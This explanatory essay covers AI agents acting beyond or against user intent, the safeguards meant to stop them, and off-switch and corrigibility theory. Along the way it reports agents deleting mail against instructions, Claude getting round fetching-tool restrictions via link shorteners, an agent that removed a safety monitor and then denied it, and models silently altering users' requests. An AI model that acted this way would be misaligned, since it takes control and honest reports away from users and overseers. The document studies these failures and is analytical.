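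This is a correlation, so asking may not have caused the difference. An agent that has recognised a delicate situation is more likely both to ask and to be careful. Even if asking accounted for the whole gap, agents that asked still overstepped in about one run in seven. In 68.4% of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after overstepping.

The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, however reasonable the agent made it sound. Real people are much less strict, as the permission experiment below shows.

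### What users notice

The Reddit accounts that Mittal and colleagues collected show a wider range of failures. They sorted the accounts into a taxonomy called MANDATE, with 23 categories in seven groups. Apart from acting outside the task and satisfying the letter of a request while missing its purpose, which came up at the start, these categories are closest to a misread intention:

| What the agent did | Share of accounts |
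|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from a plan the user had approved or expected | 11.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Planned work the user had not asked for | 1.8% |
| Acted outside its role, such as editing when it was meant to advise | 0.8% |

The two largest categories concern things the user had said or agreed to, so guessing better at what users left unsaid would not fix most of those problems. Readers usually can't tell from a forum post whether the agent had lost the instruction or ignored it. Complaints about agents failing to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of accounts between January 2025 and June 2026, while complaints about agents wasting time and money rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that people now give them bigger jobs.

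The 73 experienced users in the survey rated more severe failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. The failures they judged both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and falsely reporting that work was done. If they are right, users' own attention is least reliable for catching the most severe failures.

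But these ratings are of short written scenarios, so they measure what people expect to notice, and each category had only 14 to 17 raters. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. The severity ratings may also understate the consequences. One participant threw away everything an agent had done and redid the work by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious.

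The sample is narrow too. All eight forums are about AI tools, many of them for programming, and two supplied more than half of the posts. In the survey, 45% of participants were software engineers. Forum users also tend to post about striking failures and forget dull ones. The program that extracted the accounts was usually right when it flagged one, but it missed about a third of those that human readers found. The taxonomy is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does for people outside the sample.

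### Asking before irreversible steps

The most common safeguard is to make the agent ask before it does anything serious. For this to prevent an unwanted action, the agent has to recognise that the action is serious, and the person has to say no. If these happen with probabilities $r$ and $d$, the share of unwanted actions stopped is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = r \times d.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $d = 0.6$, the safeguard stops only 54% of them.

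The false tip shows how $r$ can be close to zero. A tip form has the same text boxes and button as a newsletter sign-up, so the two can look alike to an agent working through web pages. A rule to ask before irreversible steps would have helped only if the model had recognized that submitting the tip was irreversible. In the security tests, by contrast, Claude had been told that nothing outside the simulation was within reach, so on that information no step could have been serious. The agent greatly underestimates how bad a mistake would be, then correctly concludes from the earlier rule for acting or asking that it needn't ask.

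Mittal and colleagues suggest a "dry run", in which the agent shows the user the whole sequence of steps before taking any of them. The user sees even the steps the agent considers trivial, so a dry run would probably have exposed the tip. It would not have saved Yue's emails if the agent had lost her instruction halfway through an approved plan.

A written instruction to ask first, like Yue's, is also the easiest safeguard to lose. Yet when Mittal and colleagues surveyed users, rewriting the instructions was the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of the changes those users described. Software can instead block deletion until the user presses a button, which works even if the model can no longer see the instruction.

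### Rules that users write themselves

If agents can't reliably judge what is serious, users could decide that in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no software background. Each person supervised the agent through the simulated day described earlier, in which it tried seven things nobody had asked for.

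One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened actions | Wrote own rules |
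|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection, though they felt just as much in control as the others. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they stopped was 20 percentage points lower than among people who had to approve every action, and about 14 points lower than among people who had a model screen actions. The second difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

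This was because most of them had put off the decision. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When the agent asked, people mostly said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Of the 23 people whose rules led to a question about reading the user's private messages, 17 approved it. A "never" rule for private information would not have interfered with the day's goals, which never required any, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

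That approval rate is high partly because the people who objected most strongly had chosen "never" and so were not asked. This can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. It is unclear why people who wrote rules were more lenient. They may have felt the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

The group with a screening model provides the clearest evidence about the human half of the formula. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, so $r$ was 1, and participants still approved nearly half of them. The exercise was scripted, lasted about eleven minutes, and put nobody's real money or messages at risk. People might refuse more often when their own bank account is involved, or less often after they have answered a hundred such questions.

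Rules also depend on recognising which actions are serious, because something has to decide which rule covers each action. In the experiment, the researcher had sorted the actions beforehand. The same paper describes a program that sorts them automatically, using a language model to read each tool's name and description. When tested with a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the program made most of its errors with high confidence. The program also ignores what the agent does with a tool, so it treats submitting a web form the same way whether the form books a table or accuses somebody of murder.

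### Undo and narrow access

Undo limits the harm from mistakes but does not prevent them. The permission experiment's paper proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, with undo available afterwards. This would spare users many questions, but nobody in the experiment tried it, and someone still has to decide which actions are reversible. An email in the trash folder can usually be restored for a while. The code posted on the forum can be deleted, but someone may have copied it by then, and reading a private message cannot be undone. Undo also works only if the user notices the mistake in time.

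Limiting an agent's access is the safeguard that depends least on its judgement. If Yue's agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, losing her instruction would have done no harm. The phone assistant that Nathani and colleagues tested cannot change anything until the user accepts a proposal. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic responded to its own incidents by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

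Limiting an agent's powers makes it less useful, since an agent that can't delete can't tidy the inbox even after Yue has approved its suggestions. Someone also has to foresee which powers are dangerous. Whoever let Claude Haiku 4.5 browse freely had considered logins and purchases but still left it able to send forms. Restricting an agent to reading doesn't rule out unrequested actions, because two of the seven in the permission experiment only read something, as did the agent that opened the finance file. An agent can also get around a limit, as Claude did when it used link shorteners to bypass the restrictions on its fetching tool.

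An agent's access can start narrow and widen for a particular step. Dana's assistant could be allowed to move files within the project folder but not to delete them or send them anywhere. If it misidentified some prototypes as old, she would find them in another folder on Thursday morning. To delete any files later, it would need new, temporary permission for those specific files.

Users also need to be able to stop an agent without going through the agent itself. Yue typed her orders into the same chat the agent was working from, but they had no effect, and she had to stop it at the machine itself. Cross reports a survey by the security firm Salt Security in which only 17.5% of organisations could automatically stop an agent that was behaving unexpectedly. Most of the others would have had to take the affected application offline by hand.

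## Should a system follow what was said or what it thinks was meant?

How far a system should trust its own reading over a person's words depends on how often each is wrong. Summer Yue would still have her emails if her agent had followed her exact words. But literal obedience doesn't prevent every mistake, since an agent could follow every written rule and still file the false murder tip.

### What literal obedience leaves out

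Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known case against literal obedience in the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a machine that can bring about any outcome a person specifies but doesn't know why anyone would want it. A person whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The person could have added that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and every further condition leaves something else out. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the machine judges outcomes by all the standards the person would use.

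The refrigerator exchange illustrated the same point about language. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine can also rearrange the world, so it may reach the stated outcome by a route nobody thought to forbid.

A current language model would understand that the mother has to survive. But a system can understand a purpose without acting on it, as three of the models in Kwon's experiment did. The essay therefore makes a strong case against following only the words, but it doesn't establish that a machine's guesses about what was meant are good enough to replace them.

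### Serving a goal that only the person knows

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a formal alternative in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In an *assistance game*, a machine serves a person's goal while uncertain what that goal is. The person and the machine both try to maximise

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the machine, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The symbol $\theta$ stands for what the person cares about. Only the person knows it, and the machine starts with a prior over its possible values.

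Inverse planning usually treats the person as someone who acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, both players receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine to learn, without anyone programming either aim. Someone who wants coffee might pick up the grinder before filling the kettle, just so the assistant doesn't make tea. The best way to teach depends on what the machine already believes, so the person's strategy in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) takes those beliefs into account.

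Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation. Early studies mostly used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved to building structures in the game Minecraft, with around $10^{400}$ possible goals, and its assistant helped people finish a building in fewer actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to learn to work together almost as well as possible over repeated encounters, even if the person wants something different each time. These results make the approach more practical, though a Minecraft structure is still much easier to specify than what Dana wants from a client meeting.

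### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same group, uses a small assistance game to study correction. A machine is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. If the machine defers to a person who judges perfectly, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad, which is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average. The machine does better by leaving the off switch alone, even without a reward for obedience, because the person's decision is based on information the machine lacks.

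Two assumptions do the work here: the machine is uncertain what the person wants, and the person is at least somewhat rational. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e.$$

This falls below 4 when $e$ exceeds one third. A machine that relies on its own estimates will then calculate that ignoring the switch is better.

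If the person refuses good actions with probability $r$ and allows bad ones with probability $b$, deferring to them is worth $8(1-r) - 4b$. In the permission experiment, people whose questions had first gone through a screening model approved about 46% of the actions nobody had requested. With $b = 0.46$ and $r = 0$, deferring is still worth about 6.2. Apart from the delay, deferring to someone who approves everything is no worse than acting at once. In this example, careless approval weakens human oversight, but the machine has a reason to bypass the person only if the person also refuses good actions.

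*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the person's preferences as a random draw that only the person sees. This makes it possible to calculate the machine's best choice under different assumptions about its beliefs and patterns of human error.

### Overruling an imperfect person

Asking permission still leaves the last word to the person. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a machine that can overrule an order outright. At each step the person orders an action, and the machine either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action $a$ to the person is

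$$R(a) = \theta_1\phi_1(a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(a),$$

where $\phi_i(a)$ is how much of feature $i$ the action has (its speed or cost, for example) and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature. The person knows these weights but sometimes orders the wrong thing, in the same noisy way that inverse planning assumes.

An obedient machine carries out every order. An inferring machine estimates the weights from all the orders so far and then does whatever is best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the difference the *autonomy advantage*,

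$$\Delta = E\big[R(\text{machine's choice}) - R(\text{person's order})\big].$$

For an obedient machine, $\Delta$ is zero, since it does exactly as well as the person's own judgement. A machine that has a correct model of the person and acts on its average estimate of the weights provably does at least as well as the obedient one at every step. The best machine obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

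In the simulations, each run had a person with random weights on ten features, and each step offered ten actions with random features. The inferring machine estimated the weights by *maximum likelihood*, choosing those that made the past orders most probable and ignoring any prior. As it learned, its lead over the obedient machine grew towards the highest possible value, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were right. With more error-prone people, the machine eventually gained more from acting on its own judgement, but it took longer to learn because their orders were less informative.

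An advantage of maximum likelihood is that the machine almost always obeys at first, because the weights that make a single order most probable are ones under which it was the right order. A machine that uses a prior might overrule even a first order because few people want what was ordered. Milli and colleagues prove that if any machine that infers preferences would follow a person's first order, the maximum-likelihood machine follows it too.

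All this assumes the machine has the right list of features. Suppose a coffee machine models people's preferences using only cup size, with each person wanting either as much coffee as possible or as little as possible. Someone orders a medium because it fits the cup holder in their car. No weight on size makes medium the best choice, so the machine treats the order as a mistake and serves a small or a large every time.

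In the simulations with faulty models, a machine whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A machine whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and it still did better than one that simply obeyed. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few. Getting the person's error rate wrong did not change what the maximum-likelihood machine did, but it did affect the machine that would have been best with a correct model.

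The coffee machine can also detect its problem. A maximum-likelihood machine should nearly always choose to follow a person's first order. If it would choose not to, its model is probably missing something, and it should fall back on obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience for now.

The experiments used simulated people who followed the kind of rule the theory assumes. The results show when inference can beat obedience, but not how large the advantage would be with real people in a kitchen or an office. The weights that represent a person's preferences also stay fixed, so the machine will tend to treat a change of mind as a mistake.

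### A machine that is sure

The argument from the off switch depends on uncertainty, which learning reduces. If the machine gives probability $p$ to the action being good, and the values are again +10 and −20, deferring beats acting at once only when

$$\frac{e}{1-e} < \frac{2(1-p)}{p}.$$

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% |
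| 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% |

Hardly anyone's judgement is good enough for the last two rows. A completely certain machine gains nothing from deferring, even to someone who never makes mistakes.

High confidence builds up quickly. Suppose a person orders the drink they want 90% of the time, and the machine starts by treating coffee and tea as equally likely to be the favourite. After nine orders for coffee and one for tea, the odds in favour of coffee are $9^8$ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. If the person no longer likes coffee, the machine will overrule the order for tea and keep overruling such orders for some time.

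Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which describes cases where a mistake in the machine's reward model removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. The command is supposed to correct the mistake, but the machine interprets the command using the same faulty model.

A machine with good reason to be confident should act on that confidence, because if an action really is good in 99.9% of such cases, most attempts to stop it are mistakes. But the person who can switch it off can't tell whether its confidence is justified, and the consequences of getting this wrong are serious. Suppose the machine puts the probability that an action is good at 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.5, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine will act at once, which is worth −5 on average, whereas deferring to the person would have been worth 3.5.

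Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley researchers, suggests in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the machine should never rule out any preference a person could logically have. Then it can't become certain of something false just because the true preference was missing from the ones it considered. This would help the coffee machine, but it is hard to do fully. It also doesn't resolve cases in which opposite preferences fit all possible behaviour, and a tiny remaining doubt has little effect on the calculation in the table.

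A system can also treat unexpected behaviour as a warning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* mentions designs in which a robot becomes less confident when it observes actions its model can't explain, and then does nothing. This limits the damage if doing nothing is safe, but it doesn't help when a wrong model fits the person's behaviour well.

Carey suggests looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance as long as one small, checked component works correctly. The machine would still infer what people want in its ordinary work, but whether it stops would not depend on those inferences. It will sometimes stop when it should have continued, but for most tasks that seems a minor drawback, since somebody can usually start it again.

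### Meaning, then checking

In the late 1960s, Warren Teitelman wrote a feature called "Do What I Mean" that guessed what a programmer had intended when a command contained an error. According to the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, a colleague once typed a command to delete old backup files, whose names all ended in a dollar sign. There were no such files, so the program treated the dollar sign as a typing error and started to delete everything on the disk. It had deleted about half a dozen files before he stopped it.

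In a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd proposed a safeguard called "do what I mean and check". The system works out what the person meant, then checks with them before doing anything with large or uncertain consequences. It aims to follow the person's instructions as intended, not to do whatever it believes would be best for them. A command to stop is then the latest instruction, so the system doesn't have to be unsure of the person's deeper preferences to obey it.

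As the false tip showed, the check works only if the system recognises which actions are consequential. People also disagree about how far the idea extends. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, accepts that language models are good at doing what people mean, but doubts that this will be enough once systems become very capable. It warns that a system that always follows the spirit of its rules may reason its way to conclusions that none of the rules' writers wanted.

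"What I mean" can itself mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates a number of targets that a machine could aim at. For someone who says "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon", they come apart like this:

| What the machine follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Book a flight at 4 am with two changes because it is €3 cheaper |
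| Intentions | Book a cheap flight at a reasonable hour |
| Preferences shown by behaviour | Book a direct flight, because this person has always paid extra for one |
| Preferences the person would have if well informed | Book the train, because of a strike the person hasn't heard about |
| Interests | Book nothing, because the person is exhausted and needs a rest |

Gabriel also discusses moral values, which bring in everyone else the trip affects. Each target has its own problem. Instructions are too literal, people can intend harmful things, and behaviour includes habits that people regret. Acting on a person's interests could let a machine overrule a competent adult.

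A person can easily check whether the machine followed an instruction, and can usually tell whether it understood the intention, but will find it much harder to dispute a claim about what they would want if they knew more. A sensible assistant would therefore mention the strike before booking the train, but might at most remark that the trip sounds tiring. Gabriel argues that since people disagree about values, the task is to find principles they could still accept as fair. He does not declare one target correct for every case.

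### Opening both doors

An assistant can sometimes help without deciding which goal a person has. In the clinic corridor, the door system could unlock both the pharmacy and the X-ray department instead of guessing which one the visitor wants.

Researchers measure this kind of help as *empowerment*, which is roughly how much a person's choice of action affects what happens next. For a person in situation $s$, it is

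$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s'),$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$, and $I$ is the information, in bits, that the action gives about the outcome. If each action leads with certainty to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. With both doors locked, the visitor stays in the corridor whatever they do, so there is one outcome and the value is 0. Unlocking one door raises it to 1 bit, and unlocking both raises it to about 1.6.

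*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea against assistants that infer a goal. Empowerment did better when the goal was ambiguous or missing from the inference-based assistant's list of possible goals, the cases where inference does worst.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that completes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study of eighteen people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. The study is small, but it suggests that stopping at the right point can help programmers more than correctly guessing what comes next.

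Empowerment counts a person's options whether or not the person wants them. Unlocking a broom cupboard would raise the visitor's score to 2 bits. People also achieve things by closing options. When Dana finally decides to delete the old prototypes, an assistant that always kept as many options open as possible would try to talk her out of it. One person's options can also reduce another's, as when the X-ray room is occupied.

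### What developers ask for

Developers of AI systems have to choose among these positions in practice, and three of them have published documents describing the behaviour they want.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Claude should find the most plausible reading without assuming too much about what a person "really" wants, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concern but should fix it the programmer's way.

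OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to go beyond their specific instructions while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summed this up as grasping what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

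*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that is against both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Hieronymi drew the same distinction between predicting a choice and making it.

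Under OpenAI's Model Spec, each instruction has a level of authority, and preferences the model infers from context never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if a supplier's bank details have changed. The model also shouldn't infer that somebody wants a one-sided answer. Users can have one only if they ask, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

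In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal, a technology magazine for educators, reported that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the code, a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

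Anthropic and OpenAI have requirements similar to this last one. Anthropic tells Claude that reporting a task as impossible is much better than getting around a safeguard, and OpenAI forbids GPT to evade a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. None of the three companies relies on a model's uncertainty to make it accept correction. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, OpenAI requires GPT to support correction and shutdown, and Microsoft requires its models to accept being switched off. This is close to Carey's approach, except that the companies rely on training rather than on a small component that someone has checked.

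The companies differ more over how to guide a model when its instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement, accepting that this makes the model less predictable, and keeps strict rules for cases where errors would be very serious. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's revised Spec is still a set of principles and rules of action, and that the contrast with Anthropic has grown. Anthropic goes furthest towards serving interests, one of the aims on Gabriel's list, since it describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions". OpenAI wants the model to consider what a better-informed user might choose, but mainly so that it can raise this with the user. The reported parts of Microsoft's draft deal much more with control than with interpretation.

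They also differ over who can waive an unstated limit. The revised Spec lets users explicitly override the default that the model should control the side effects of its work. Mowshowitz regrets this, and also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they offer little help in hard cases. Everyone agrees about the angry email. Examples would be most useful for the much harder case of a request whose author would be annoyed by either a question or a wrong guess.

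### Whether models comply

A company's models may not behave as its written guidelines intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, so compliance with it could not be measured.

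OpenAI built a compliance test in which a separate model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades answers against the Spec. The team checked the grading criteria with sample answers that people had already labelled as compliant or not. This makes the grades more credible, though a GPT model grading other GPT models may share some of their misreadings.

In outside tests, agents sometimes depart from the user's words even when the work looks complete. *MultiVerse* (2026) took tasks that a reference model could solve and added instructions about how to behave, such as when to ask for clarification or which steps to avoid. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent got everything else right but broke an instruction. This share partly reflects the design, since the instructions were added to make the tasks harder. Models can follow such instructions, as GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of those about asking for clarification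 and making assumptions.

Models can also alter or weaken a request without telling the user, which is more troubling. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often 15 models did this when given 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. The models could comply, or they could keep their suggested changes visibly separate from the draft.

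| Model | Silent changes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two from Anthropic | 5.8% |

The gap was widest in sensitive fields. In legal work, the two Claude models made silent changes in 70.8% of cases and the others in 19.9%. In human resources, the figures were 66.7% and 5.1%.

Anthropic, which developed these models, goes further than the other developers towards serving people's deeper interests, but the experiment can't establish that this approach leads to overruling people, because the companies' training differs in many other ways. Silent changes also break Anthropic's own rules, which allow Claude to decline part of a task but not to pass off a watered-down version as the real thing. The difference between the models is too large to be chance, even though each model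 answered each request only once. However, the counts depend on what qualifies as weakening an instruction, which people can dispute when the text is a contract, and AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells competing AI systems to businesses.

AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of these changes over four turns. In 75.4% of cases, the model replied that it had substituted its own judgement. Like the apology from Yue's agent, such an admission is weak evidence of why the change happened. It shows that a user who notices the change can usually get the model to acknowledge it, but someone who signs the contract without comparing it with the request has no reason to ask.

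User satisfaction may not reveal the problem. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant was displacing people's own judgement about facts, values or what to do. Severe cases were rare, at roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the kind. But users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this more favourably than usual. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written for them, and some of those users said they regretted doing so.
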